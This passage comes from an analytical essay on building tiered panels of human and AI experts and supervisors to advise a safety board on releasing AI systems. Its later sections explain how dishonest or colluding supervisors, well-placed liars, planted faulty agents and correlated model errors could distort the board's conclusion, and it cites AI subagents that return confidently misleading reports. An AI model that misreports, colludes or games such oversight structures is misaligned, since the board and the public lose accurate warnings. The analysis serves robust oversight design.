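Local supervisors can also improve accuracy by judging the experts as well as counting them. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, study this in a model based on academic conferences, where senior researchers decide how much weight each reviewer's opinion deserves. Experts vote on a yes-or-no question, and a judge gives each vote a weight. As with votes from language models, the ideal weight is the log odds of being right, but the judge doesn't know how competent the experts are. She knows only how often each of them would agree with her. If she is right with probability p and an expert with probability q, they agree with probability

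pq + (1−p)(1−q)

and she uses the log odds of that figure as the expert's weight.

The judge who weights the experts needn't be very accurate. In one example, five experts are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. A simple majority is right 82% of the time, and the best possible weighting, which follows the strongest expert alone, is right 90% of the time. Weights from a judge who is right only 60% of the time give 89.8%. Abramowitz and colleagues prove that any judge who is right more than half the time will rank the experts correctly and give positive weight only to those who are better than chance.

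They also test whether taking someone off the panel to act as judge improves accuracy. In simulations with ten people who are all better than chance, one judge and nine experts reach 98.0% accuracy when every level of competence is equally likely, compared with 95.0% for ten experts voting equally. When very competent people are rare, the figures are 92.5% and 86.5%. A second judge doesn't improve accuracy in either case. If competence is spread evenly but some people may be worse than chance, appointing a single judge usually makes the panel less accurate, because a bad judge gives the good experts negative weight and their correct votes then count against the right answer.

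These judges all weigh the same experts, so the simulations don't show what a second level of supervisors would do, and Abramowitz and colleagues leave deeper hierarchies to future work. Their results suggest that supervisors who are reliably better than chance can make up for the loss of an expert. For a safety board, the difficult assumption is that a judge knows exactly how often she and each expert would agree. A local supervisor who meets nine engineers for the first time doesn't know this, though she could form some opinion of their competence from their rationales.

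### Approvals that need several signatures

In many organisations, a proposal reaches the top only if each manager along the way approves it. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares this arrangement, called a hierarchy, with a polyarchy, in which any one of several people can approve a proposal. Individuals sometimes reject good proposals and accept bad ones, and the arrangement determines how their errors combine.

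Suppose two reviewers work independently, and each passes 90% of good work and 20% of bad work.

| Rule | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 20% |
| Both must approve | 81% | 4% |
| Either may approve | 99% | 36% |

Requiring both reviewers to sign off gives a different result from requiring only one when the reviewers disagree, which happens for 18% of good items and 32% of bad ones. If good and bad items are equally common, the odds that a disputed item is good are 9 to 16, or a 36% chance. Requiring both signatures is then better if accepting a bad item does more than 9/16 as much harm as rejecting a good one. If only one item in twenty is bad, accepting a bad item must do more than about eleven times as much harm.

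A safety board deciding on releases would probably want both signatures, because releasing a dangerous system could do far more harm than delaying a safe one. The opposite rule is better for warnings. In the board's tree, an engineer's warning has to get past a local supervisor and a higher one. If each passes on 90% of real warnings and 20% of false ones, the board hears 81% of the real ones. If either supervisor could send a warning straight to the board, it would hear 99%. It would also have to read, on average, 18 out of every 50 false warnings instead of 2, but that seems worthwhile for a better chance of hearing about a serious attack.

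Sah and Stiglitz extend the comparison to committees in a second article, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), which also weighs the gains from extra evaluation against its cost. The amount of extra reviewing depends on the rule as well as the number of reviewers. If 95% of the work is good, a second reviewer has to read about 87% of it when approval always requires both signatures, but about 13% when reading only what the first reviewer rejected.

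The figures assume that the reviewers make independent mistakes. If a badly written warning puts off both supervisors, a second reader adds little protection under either rule. Even with independent reviewers, a chain of approvals fixes in advance how every split verdict is resolved. If both verdicts were sent up instead, the board could decide what to do when the supervisors disagreed.

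## What is lost when reasons are summarised from level to level?

A supervisor can combine nine independent pieces of evidence into one number without losing anything, but she can't do this with nine explanations. Yet if no supervisor shortened the explanations she received, the board would have to read those of all 729 experts. Srinivasan and colleagues say that the few rationales that reach the root still combine all the relevant information, but don't explain how a supervisor could shorten her group's reasons and still keep that information.

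### What a combined rationale has to keep

The next supervisor must be able to recognise evidence she has already counted. When she combines two groups, the correct total is

evidence of group 1 + evidence of group 2 − evidence they share

so she needs to know what they share and how much it is worth.

In the earlier example, two groups that share a study of previous releases (+1.0) report 1.2 and 1.4, and the correct total is 1.6, or 83%. Suppose the second group's supervisor writes that previous releases and one analyst's own tests both give cause for concern. This is true but doesn't name the study, so the higher supervisor mistakes the concern about previous releases for a new finding, adds the two totals and reports 2.6, or 93%.

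Careful work later won't remove the error. If a third group cites the study and adds a finding worth +0.2, she recognises the study and adds only the 0.2. She is now at 2.8 (94%) instead of 1.8 (86%). Her rationale lists the study and the "concern about previous releases" as two pieces of evidence, and the board has no reason to doubt it.

Naming the study without its weight would solve only part of the problem. She would know that the second group's 1.4 included some repetition, but not whether to subtract 0.4 or the full 1.4. She could use the first group's figure of 1.0, but two groups may well interpret the same study differently.

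Evidence against a group's conclusion matters too. Suppose one group has five small findings worth +0.2 each, while another has a test worth +3.0 and an expert's objection worth −2.0. Both groups report 73%, and a hurried supervisor might describe both as moderately concerned. If the test then turns out to be faulty, the first group should stay at 73% and the second should fall to 12%. A higher supervisor can make that correction only if the summary listed the test and the objection separately.

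The same goes for doubt about a source. Suppose a sound study would find a problem 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, while a flawed study would find one half the time either way. A finding of a problem is then worth +1.4 from a sound study and nothing from a flawed one. A group that thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the study is flawed should count the finding as about +1.0. If another group has checked the study and found it sound, the figure should rise to +1.4, but a supervisor who reads only "+1.0" doesn't know that the first group lowered the figure because of that doubt.

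### How organisations lose the evidence

*Organizations* (March and Simon, 1993; first published in 1958) describes uncertainty absorption, in which people draw a conclusion from evidence and pass on the conclusion instead of the evidence. An analyst might write that 18 of 20 safeguards held, her supervisor that the safeguards mostly held, and the next supervisor that the safeguards work. The reader at the top can't tell how much evidence there was or whether it supports the conclusion, even though nobody set out to mislead anyone.

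The economist Oliver Williamson modelled how such losses build up in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). In his model, each rank achieves only a fraction of what the rank above intends, and the fractions multiply, which limits how large a firm can usefully grow. The same arithmetic applies to reports travelling upward. If each rewriting kept 90% of what mattered, 81% would survive the two rewritings in the board's tree of nines, and 59% would survive the five in a tree of threes. The constant fraction is an assumption, and it probably overstates how much survives, because qualifications and citations are likely to be cut first.

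The best-known figures come from the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. The gap is 6.9 in log odds, as large as the shift from seven studies like the one in the example. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers were far closer.

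Reporting may not have caused the gap in Feynman's figures. He suggested that the managers may have wanted to reassure the government and protect their funding, or that they may have believed their own number, which would mean they had hardly communicated with their engineers. The commission's main report describes a clearer loss. Engineers at the company that made the rocket boosters opposed the launch, and the company had first recommended in writing against launching below 53°F. The officials who made the final decision received the company's revised conclusion but didn't know about the first recommendation or the engineers' opposition.

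### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI built a tree of summaries so that people could train and judge a model on whole books without reading them. A program cut each book into about 200 pieces of roughly 600 tokens. A version of GPT-3 summarised each piece, then summarised those summaries ten to thirteen at a time until one remained, usually after three rounds of merging. The final summary could have at most 384 tokens, about a 300th of the book. The board's tree compresses less, since it turns 729 reports into nine.

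The model learnt from example summaries that people wrote and from their choices between pairs of its own summaries. At each step, people read only the short text the model was given. Collecting the same kind of data on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per item.

For the final test, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. These ratings are now out of date, because that model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time and some current models could read most novels whole.

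People rated the summaries of whole books well below the summaries from any single step. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors accumulating from level to level. People checked each step's summary against the text the model had just read, not against the book, so a higher summary wasn't marked down for repeating something a lower one had made up. In a tree of experts, a higher supervisor who sees only combined reports can't catch such errors either.

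Some errors came from reading a passage without its context. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, and the model wrote that he was asking to marry her. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he was asking her to dance. A local supervisor could similarly misjudge a test result if the experts who know how the test works are in another group.

Wu and colleagues also worried about themes that a book builds from small hints, such as growing resentment, where each hint is too minor for a chapter summary. A deliberation tree partly addresses this because it passes up numbers as well as rationales. Suppose nine groups each notice an oddity worth +0.2 and include it in their beliefs but not in their rationales. If the oddities are independent, adding the beliefs gives the correct total of +1.8. If all nine groups saw the same oddity, the correct total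 is +0.2, but the rationales don't show that the groups saw the same thing.

The people who judged the summaries were told to mark them down for gratuitous small details, an instruction that would make this problem worse in a tree of experts. It suits summaries of a novel, but a citation is also a small detail, so a supervisor model trained this way could learn to drop the name of the study. The instruction to mark doubt in square brackets, as in "[maybe]", would be worth copying.

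The summaries didn't always keep the most important material either. The highest-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir by a version of the model trained only to imitate human examples mentions a woman with breast cancer but leaves out his election victory and his health-care law. In a separate test, a second model answered questions about books and films using either the final summary or the longer set of summaries one level below. Its answers were closer to the reference answers when it used the longer set, scoring 21.0 against 18.5 on a measure of shared wording. Longer texts contain more information, so the gap reflects how much was lost in the final shortening, not how well the model chose what to keep.

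### Reports from AI subagents

A more recent study, *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), measures a single handover in a system where a main AI agent splits a research question among subagents. Each subagent searches the web separately and returns a short report with findings, citations and remaining uncertainty. Before the main agent sees a report, the same underlying model checks whether the evidence supports it.

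Another language model, which knew the correct answer, then judged the reports. It labelled a report harmful if the report made a confident and materially misleading claim. On a benchmark of difficult web searches, it labelled between 10% and 14% of reports harmful, depending on how the system had been trained. If each of the board's nine reports independently had a 10% chance of being misleading, there would be a 61% chance that at least one was.

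That comparison is loose. The subagents had to find the evidence as well as summarise it, so some of the misleading reports may reflect bad searches. The version with the lowest rate had also trained on labels from the same judge, and may partly have learnt that judge's preferences. The figure excludes omissions, because the judge counted an incomplete report as neutral.

A model can still answer more accurately when it works from subagents' condensed reports. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large model, answered 75.3% of the questions correctly with subagents and 67.4% without them. A smaller model gained nothing from subagents before training (58.0% with them, 59.0% without) but benefited from them after training (73.5% with, 66.5% without). The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of short reports from the benefit of dividing up the search.

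### What it costs to keep more

A list of sources is the most direct remedy. Each line could give a source, its weight and any doubt about it in a dozen words. If the 729 experts drew on 300 sources between them, the board could read the full list in about 48 minutes at the pace assumed for the original reports. If each expert also had two findings of her own, those 1,458 lines would add nearly four hours.

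Supervisors could shorten the list by adding up the findings that only one expert has, since these can't cause double-counting. To identify them, a local supervisor would need to know what the other 80 groups have found, which she could look up in a register for the whole tree. Experts would enter each source under a standard name, and software would flag any source that more than one group used. At five minutes per expert, this would take about 61 hours of work in total, though the experts could do it in parallel. The register would work well for published studies but badly for sources without a standard name, such as two conversations with the same informant.

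To protect minority views, each local supervisor could quote the strongest objection to her group's conclusion in the expert's own words. At 100 words each, all 81 objections would take the board 108 minutes to read. If each higher supervisor passed on only one of her nine, the board would need 12 minutes, but an engineer's warning would have to be selected twice to reach the board. For a decision about a dangerous release, the extra hour and a half seems worthwhile.

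The remaining option is to let supervisors open the original reports. Suppose the board finds an alarming sentence in one of its nine reports. Without references, it may have to read nine local supervisors' reports to find the group the sentence came from, and then that group's nine originals. Reading all 18 takes three hours. If every statement cites the report it came from at the level below, the board needs to read only two reports, which takes 20 minutes.

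In their work on books, Wu and colleagues count this kind of tracing as an advantage of the tree. They also thought that letting people consult the original text might have reduced the build-up of errors, especially if a model could answer questions about it. They didn't try this, partly because their models could read only a little text at once. In the earlier example, a board today could have a language model search all 729 reports for the study's name, which would reveal the missing citation within minutes if the expert had named the study.

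Tracing exposes inventions much better than omissions. The board can discover that an invented claim has no source, but an omission leaves it nothing to trace, and reading everything would take the 120 hours that the tree was meant to save. Wu and colleagues found that their summaries changed considerably when they moved only the points where the program divided the book. A board with AI supervisors could use this variation to find omissions, by regrouping the experts' reports at random and running the tree again. Each run would take another 819 readings, which is feasible for language models but not for 90 people. If the hole that one engineer noticed reached the board in two runs out of five, the board would know to open her report. The method would miss anything that the supervisors dropped every time, and copies of one model may well drop the same things.

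## What happens when some experts or supervisors are wrong or dishonest?

A local supervisor in the board's tree might misread a table and report that an attack is unlikely when her group thought it likely. If one language model supervises all 81 bottom groups, it might make the same mistake about a test in every group. A supervisor who owns shares in the company might leave out the worst findings on purpose. Extra readers help against random mistakes, but not against a mistake that all the readers make. The damage a dishonest person can do depends largely on her position in the tree.

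### Random mistakes

The theory of random mistakes comes from early computing. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) asked how a machine could give reliable answers when each of its parts sometimes failed. One of his parts takes three yes-or-no signals and outputs the majority, except when it fails and outputs the opposite. A tree of such parts is a layered vote in which each supervisor reports the majority of three votes from the layer below, but sometimes reports the opposite.

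If each report that reaches a supervisor is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the majority of three is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³. If she then reports the opposite of the majority with probability d, her own report is wrong with probability

d + (1 − 2d)(3e² − 2e³)

and this becomes the e for the next level.

Whether the tree works depends on what happens when reports are only slightly better than chance. If they are right 51% of the time, the majority of three is right about 51.5% of the time, so voting multiplies the margin over chance by 1.5. Misreporting multiplies it by 1 − 2d. The margin can therefore grow from level to level only if 1.5 × (1 − 2d) is greater than 1, which means that d must be below 1/6. The error rate then settles at

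½ × (1 − √((1 − 6d)/(1 − 2d)))

For d = 5%, the answer is wrong about 5.9% of the time, however many experts the board adds. If d is 1/6 or more, accuracy falls towards 50% as the tree gets deeper.

The table gives the accuracy of the final answer when each expert is right 60% of the time.

| How often each supervisor misreports | 27 experts, 3 levels | 729 experts, 6 levels | Limit with more levels |
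|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80.3% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 5% | 72.7% | 89.1% | 94.1% |
| 10% | 66.3% | 74.3% | 85.4% |
| 20% | 57.1% | 55.1% | 50% |

In the last row, consulting 729 experts through six levels of careless supervisors gives a worse answer than asking one expert.

Most of the remaining error at d = 5% comes from the root supervisor, because nobody corrects her. If she never misreported but the others still did, the limit would rise from 94% to 99%. A board with time to take care over only a few reports should therefore choose the last few.

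Larger groups tolerate more carelessness. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) extends von Neumann's calculation to majority votes in groups of any odd size. By that formula, the threshold rises from 17% for groups of three to 23% for groups of five and 30% for groups of nine. If supervisors misreport 20% of the time, the board's tree is right 73% of the time with groups of nine, compared with 55% with groups of three.

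Replacing majority vote with a cleverer rule can't help much. Sun also explains a result by Evans and Schulman that covers any way of combining yes-or-no signals in groups of k. A network can't reliably compute an answer that depends on many inputs if its parts fail more often than (1 − 1/√k)/2. That limit is 21% for groups of three and 33% for groups of nine. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) puts the limit for groups of two at (3 − √7)/4, or 8.9%, when each part of the network reports to only one other, as in a tree. It credits Hajek and Weller with first establishing the threshold for groups of three.

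All this assumes that the three reports answer the same question. When a part combines answers to different questions, von Neumann finds that its error can be as high as d + 3e, so errors add up instead of cancelling. Schemes that split a task into different pieces can have this problem, but the deliberation tree avoids it by having every expert judge the same claim.

Random mistakes also do less harm when supervisors pass up beliefs instead of votes. If the 729 experts have independent evidence worth an average of 0.1 each in log odds, and each of the 91 supervisors adds a random error with a typical size of 1, the model of Srinivasan and colleagues gives an average total of 73. The typical deviation from that average would be about 15, up from 12 with perfect supervisors. There is no ceiling like the one for votes, because the evidence grows in proportion to the number of experts, while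 the combined error grows only with the square root of that number. But overlapping information keeps totals small, so a single error can matter more. If the correct total at the root is 2.0, or 88%, an error of 1 there moves the answer to 73% or 95%.

### How position multiplies influence

A dishonest group can concentrate its false reports where they most affect the outcome. Suppose 27 experts report through a tree with three levels of majority votes, each among three reports. To control the outcome, the group needs two of the three reports in each vote it must win, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 well-placed experts are enough, whereas a direct majority vote of all 27 would take 14.

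Statisticians know this problem from data too large to store. Labo (2024), in *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians*, studies a method that replaces each batch of numbers with its median, then each batch of medians with its median, and so on. With k levels and batches of odd size b, the smallest share of the data that can corrupt the result is

((b + 1)/2b)^k

This share is 30% for three levels of threes but only 9% for six levels, where 64 of 729 inputs are enough. Larger batches also lower the share if the number of levels stays the same, because a majority of a large batch is barely more than half. With three levels, the share falls to 17% for the board's tree of nines (125 of 729) but never below 12.5%, whereas adding levels pushes it towards zero. Labo concludes that anyone who wants robustness should add capacity by widening the batches rather than adding levels.

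Changing the result takes even fewer dishonest people if they are supervisors. In the tree of threes, each supervisor just below the root represents a third of the experts, so two of them can decide the vote. One measure of a person's influence is how often their vote would change the result if everyone else voted at random. In the board's tree of nines, the figure is 2% for an expert, 7% for a local supervisor and 27% for a supervisor just below the board. In a direct vote of all 729 experts, it would be 3% for everyone. The tree therefore gives each expert slightly less influence than a direct vote would, and gives the nine supervisors just below the board much more.

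If supervisors add log odds, even one wrong or dishonest expert may be enough to reverse the conclusion. Nine reports of −1 add up to −9, which means the claim is almost certainly false. A tenth report of +10, a belief of 99.995%, changes the total to +1, or 73%. Scoring rules penalize such a report heavily when the claim proves false, but this deters only people who care more about the penalty than about the board's decision.

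In the deliberation tree, an extreme belief also needs a rationale that fits it, and Srinivasan and colleagues expect later experts to correct misleading rationales. Nobody in the group reports after the last expert, so a dishonest expert would want to report last. The supervisor could draw the order at random and give everyone a short chance to reply at the end. Neither step would protect the group from its supervisor, who writes the combined report after the experts have finished.

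### Ignoring extreme reports

A supervisor can limit the damage by using a rule that gives less weight to extreme reports. She might estimate the total by multiplying the median by nine, or use a trimmed sum, where she drops the highest and lowest reports, adds the other seven and scales up the result. Or she might limit every report to between, say, -2 and 2 before adding.

The table applies these rules to two groups of nine experts with independent evidence. In one group, a liar reports +10 and eight honest experts each report −1. In the other, everyone is honest, but one engineer has found a serious hole and reports +4, while the other eight each report −0.2.

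| Rule | Group with a liar | Group with the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.03% | 92% |
| Plain sum | 88% | 92% |
| Median × 9 | 0.01% | 14% |
| Trimmed sum | 0.01% | 14% |
| Sum with reports capped at ±2 | 0.2% | 60% |

The median and the trimmed sum discard the engineer's extreme report as completely as the liar's. No rule based only on numbers can tell the two apart, which is another reason to ask for rationales. A supervisor could instead treat a large difference between the trimmed sum and the plain sum as a warning, and read the extreme report closely before deciding whether to count it.

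Medians also waste evidence when everyone is honest. If the experts' estimates are normally distributed, the median of nine is about as accurate as the mean of six. Taking medians at three levels would make the board's 729 experts about as accurate as the mean of roughly 220. Trimming wastes much less, but if two liars in a group exaggerate in the same direction, one of their reports stays in the average.

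A robust rule at one level doesn't protect the next. *The Robustness of Estimator Composition* studies what fraction of the data someone must change substantially to change the final result substantially when rules are applied in layers. In the board's tree, if the supervisors took medians but the board added up its nine reports, 5 × 5 = 25 well-placed experts, or a single dishonest supervisor just below the board, could push the answer as far as they liked.

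### Assigning and duplicating groups

Eight experts can decide the 27-person vote only if they sit in the right places. If the board assigned seats at random, eight dishonest experts would land in a winning arrangement about once in 1,000 times.

Random seating is just as effective in the larger tree. Suppose 200 of the 729 experts are dishonest and all the honest ones vote the other way. If the dishonest experts could choose their seats, they could control eight of the nine reports that reach the board. If the board seated them at random, they would win about six of the 81 bottom groups and have less than a 0.2% chance of controlling even one report.

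If the board assigns experts to groups at random, it can no longer group together those who used the same evidence, so supervisors have more overlaps to find. The board could compromise by sorting experts by subject and then forming groups at random within each subject. Assigning experts at random also does nothing about dishonest supervisors unless the board assigns supervisors at random too.

Having two supervisors read the same group's reports gives some protection against carelessness and dishonesty. If each misreports a yes-or-no conclusion 5% of the time, independently, they disagree 9.5% of the time and are both wrong only 0.25% of the time. In the board's tree, they would disagree on about eight of the 81 groups, and someone could settle those cases by reading the original reports. The second supervisors would add 729 readings at the bottom level, and settling the disagreements about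 70 more. A dishonest supervisor would also have to persuade her counterpart to control a group's report.

Duplicates help only while their mistakes stay independent. Von Neumann also designed machines that carried each signal on many lines, and he found that the machine had to shuffle the lines between levels. Otherwise, a part could receive three copies of one signal, and its majority vote would correct nothing. Similarly, the board should send duplicate reports to different higher supervisors, or label them as duplicates, so that nobody mistakes them for separate evidence.

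### Mistakes that language models share

If nine supervisors are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong on about one question in 1,100. But if half of each supervisor's mistakes are on questions that all nine get wrong, the majority is wrong on one question in 20. Adding more supervisors of the same kind, or more levels to the hierarchy, would barely change that figure.

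Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

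The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to a deliberation tree, where the question is yes or no, so two wrong answers always agree. The relevant measure there is how often both models are wrong at once. Still, the pattern is a problem for a board that planned to use the best model from each of several companies and treat them as independent.

A 2026 forecasting study by Aitchison and others found that the forecasts of leading models can be highly correlated, and that somewhat weaker but more varied models can add a lot of information (cited in Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *Two Heads Are Better Than One*). Some of that correlation is harmless, since two accurate forecasters will agree because both are close to the truth.

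Peng and colleagues then tested whether two weaker models could together match a stronger one. They used 70 forecasters, each a particular model with a particular prompt and access to information, and sorted them into 16 overlapping comparisons of more than 1,000 questions each. In 11 of the 16, a weighted average of two weaker forecasters, with weights learnt from separate questions, matched or beat the strongest single forecaster. In the other five, its Brier score was within 5% of the strongest forecaster's. Each comparison had about 70 weaker pairs to choose from, so the result doesn't mean that any two weaker models would match a stronger one. Adding more models to the pair didn't consistently improve accuracy.

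A board might therefore do better with varied supervisors even if some are individually worse. In the example above, nine supervisors with a 10% error rate were wrong together on 5% of questions. If a more varied group of nine had a 15% error rate but only 2% of questions fooled all of them, their majority would be wrong 2.3% of the time. But the board would need a record of past questions to know that the second group's errors were less similar, because supervisors from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

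### Planting faulty agents in a team

Experiments can test these calculations by deliberately making one team member faulty. Huang, Zhou and colleagues did this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), using six systems of language-model agents on four kinds of task, including writing code and translating. They either rewrote an agent's instructions so that it made mistakes or inserted errors into its messages.

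Teams in which one agent ranked above two others that talked to each other lost 5.5% of their performance, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for the two other team structures. Letting agents challenge one another's work and adding an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages recovered up to 96.4% of the errors.

This is mildly encouraging for hierarchies, but the models are several generations old, and an inspector can spot a coding error much more easily than a slanted probability. The agents also worked on a task together instead of passing up beliefs about one claim, and their teams were too small to show how errors build up over several levels. An experiment on a deliberation tree would need to plant the same fault at different levels. For layered votes in groups of nine, the calculation above predicts that a supervisor just below the root has about 13 times as much influence as an expert.

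### Collusion between experts and supervisors

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a single group has an equilibrium in which no one can gain by changing only their own behaviour. This result leaves open whether an expert and a supervisor could gain by acting together.

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models a supervisor who can be bribed. A principal hires her to report on a worker. She sometimes finds evidence about how productive the worker is, which she can hide but can't forge. If the evidence would cost the worker money, he may pay her to hide it. The principal can prevent this by paying her at least as much for revealing the evidence as the worker would pay for her silence. Honest supervision therefore becomes more expensive as the worker has more to lose.

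A safety board would struggle to outbid a company that wanted a supervisor to keep quiet. Suppose a local supervisor's group has found evidence that would move the higher supervisor from 50% to 77%. If she hides it, she gives up an expected payment of about 0.15 before the multiplier, or about two units at a multiplier of 14. A unit is the effort of writing one rationale, so if that takes three hours, she loses about six hours' pay. A company with a product waiting for release could easily offer more. The board is also in a worse position than in Tirole's model, because the supervisor can invent or distort reasons as well as hide them.

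The payments also give a supervisor and an expert a reason to collude, even if nobody cares about the board's decision. Srinivasan and colleagues multiply the experts' rewards but not the supervisor's. The multiplier needed to cover the cost of a rationale rises from about 5 for the first expert to nearly 2,300 for the ninth. Suppose the first expert's finding should move the supervisor from 50% to 70%, and the other experts have nothing to add. The supervisor could pretend not to believe the finding until a friend repeats it in the ninth report. The friend could then expect to earn about 189 units for a finding that should have earned the first expert 0.4. The supervisor would lose only about 0.7 units by stating 50% after each of the first eight reports, and the two could share the profit.

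If everybody, including the supervisor, had the same multiplier, this scheme would be unprofitable, because the supervisor would lose more by waiting than her friend gained. However, a multiplier high enough for the ninth expert would make the early payments enormous. The board could instead pay a fixed fee for each rationale and keep the multipliers low.

Having the experts check their supervisor takes less work. They can see one another's reports and the supervisor's stated beliefs, so eight people would notice if she ignored a good finding for days. But they may not see the combined report she sends up. Letting them read it first and attach a short objection would take each expert about ten more minutes, and a dishonest supervisor would then have to win over everyone who knew what she had left out. This works less well if the experts and the supervisor are copies of one language model,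 because they may favour the same conclusion without any bribe or agreement.

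## What have experiments with people and with AI systems shown?

Researchers have tested arrangements that resemble parts of a deliberation tree, such as pooling the answers of small groups or having a language model reconcile ten forecasts.

### Small groups in a large crowd

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment most like the bottom level of a tree. At a public event in Buenos Aires in September 2015, 5,180 people answered eight questions about quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They first answered alone, with 20 seconds for each question. They then formed groups of five, and each group had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight alone again.

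The main comparison uses the 280 groups (1,400 people) with complete data. The average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. The average of three group answers was also more accurate than the average of their 15 members' first answers, but using only one or two groups was no more accurate than averaging the first answers of their five or ten members.

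It may seem odd that 20 people could beat 1,400, but averaging only removes errors that differ from person to person. Suppose people guess a tower's height 10 metres too low on average, and their guesses vary with a standard deviation of 30 metres. The typical error of an average of n guesses is then

√(10² + 30²/n)

which is 10.0 metres for 1,400 people and would be no smaller for a million. If discussion reduces the shared error to 4 metres and the groups' answers vary by 12, the average of four group answers has a typical error of √(4² + 12²/4) = 7.2 metres. Navajas and colleagues did find that the groups' answers were less biased than the average of their members' first answers, although the statistical evidence for this was only moderate (p = 0.03).

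Discussion also moved the opinions of people in the same group closer together and those of different groups further apart. A single discussion among the whole crowd might have settled on an extreme answer, but the extremes partly cancel when there are many separate discussions. When Navajas and colleagues averaged the revised answers of people from different groups, the error was 26% lower on average than when they averaged the same number of answers from fewer groups. A deliberation tree has this advantage at the bottom level, where the groups don't see one another's reports.

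The improvement probably came from exchanging reasons. Answering a second time had little effect on its own, since the error of the averaged answers fell by less than 3% on the questions that nobody discussed. The groups' answers were also more accurate than seven simple formulas applied to their members' first answers, including the median and an average weighted by confidence. In a repeat of the experiment with 100 students, Navajas and colleagues asked how each group had reached agreement. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students gave sharing arguments an average rating of 7.7, and averaging their estimates about 4. Their account fits the other results, although people don't always know how they came to a decision.

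The evidence is narrower than the size of the crowd suggests. The groups discussed only four questions, and the students answered the same four. Some of the paper's p-values are below 10⁻⁴⁰, but they come from drawing 1,000 random samples from the same crowd. They show that the result is stable for these people and questions, but they don't show that it would hold for others. The questions also had known numerical answers, and nobody had a reason to mislead the group.

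No one in the Buenos Aires experiment acted as a supervisor either. A moderator wrote down each group's number, and the researchers averaged the numbers. The groups didn't pass on their reasons, so the experiment supports discussing reasons within a group but doesn't show whether it is worth passing them up to a supervisor.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work by Baccini and others that also favours small groups. Among people with biased beliefs, small groups were more likely than large ones to arrive at the truth, though the result depended on how strong the bias was. This finding agrees with Kao and Couzin's model, in which a worthless shared cue has more influence in a large group than in a small one.

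### Delphi and the persuasion tournament

Navajas and colleagues suggest that their findings could improve methods that avoid face-to-face discussion. In Delphi, the best known of these methods, experts answer a question separately, and a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, sometimes with reasons. The experts then revise their answers, usually over several rounds. The facilitator does much of a local supervisor's job, and anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the others by reputation alone.

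In 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early test in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to reduce American arms production by a given amount. Their estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first, and from 167 to 360 by the fifth round. Nobody knew the right answer, so the experts may have converged on a wrong one.

In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies of Delphi's accuracy. Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Many of these experiments used students. The summaries participants saw between rounds often contained only averages or ranges, so the experiments are better evidence for letting people revise their answers anonymously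 than for passing on reasons.

Exchanging reasons doesn't always lead people to agree. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 people to estimate the chances of human extinction and other disasters. About half were specialists, and the others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. Over several months, they made forecasts alone and in teams and tried to persuade one another, but their beliefs hardly converged. The final median estimate that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among specialists in AI and 0.38% among superforecasters.

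Ezra Karger, the lead author of the tournament's report, also co-wrote the paper that introduced the deliberation tree. In that paper's model, everyone shares the same prior, so a specialist and a superforecaster who had read each other's rationales would end up with the same belief. If neither changed their belief and the supervisor still adopted the latest one, she would finish at 3% or 0.38%, depending on who reported last.

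A supervisor in that position would have to work out whether the two sides had different evidence or different starting points. The tournament is an extreme case, because nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions and the outcome won't be known for decades. Past events are a better guide to the board's question about cyber attacks within a year. But the experts could still disagree about how far those events apply to a new AI system, and more reading might not settle the disagreement.

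### A supervisor who reads ten forecasts

*AIA Forecaster* describes a system with a supervisor much like a local supervisor in a tree. Ten runs of the same language model act as the experts. Each researches the question separately and produces a probability with its reasoning, and a supervisor model then combines these forecasts. The runs have the same training, but they can find different evidence because each chooses its own searches.

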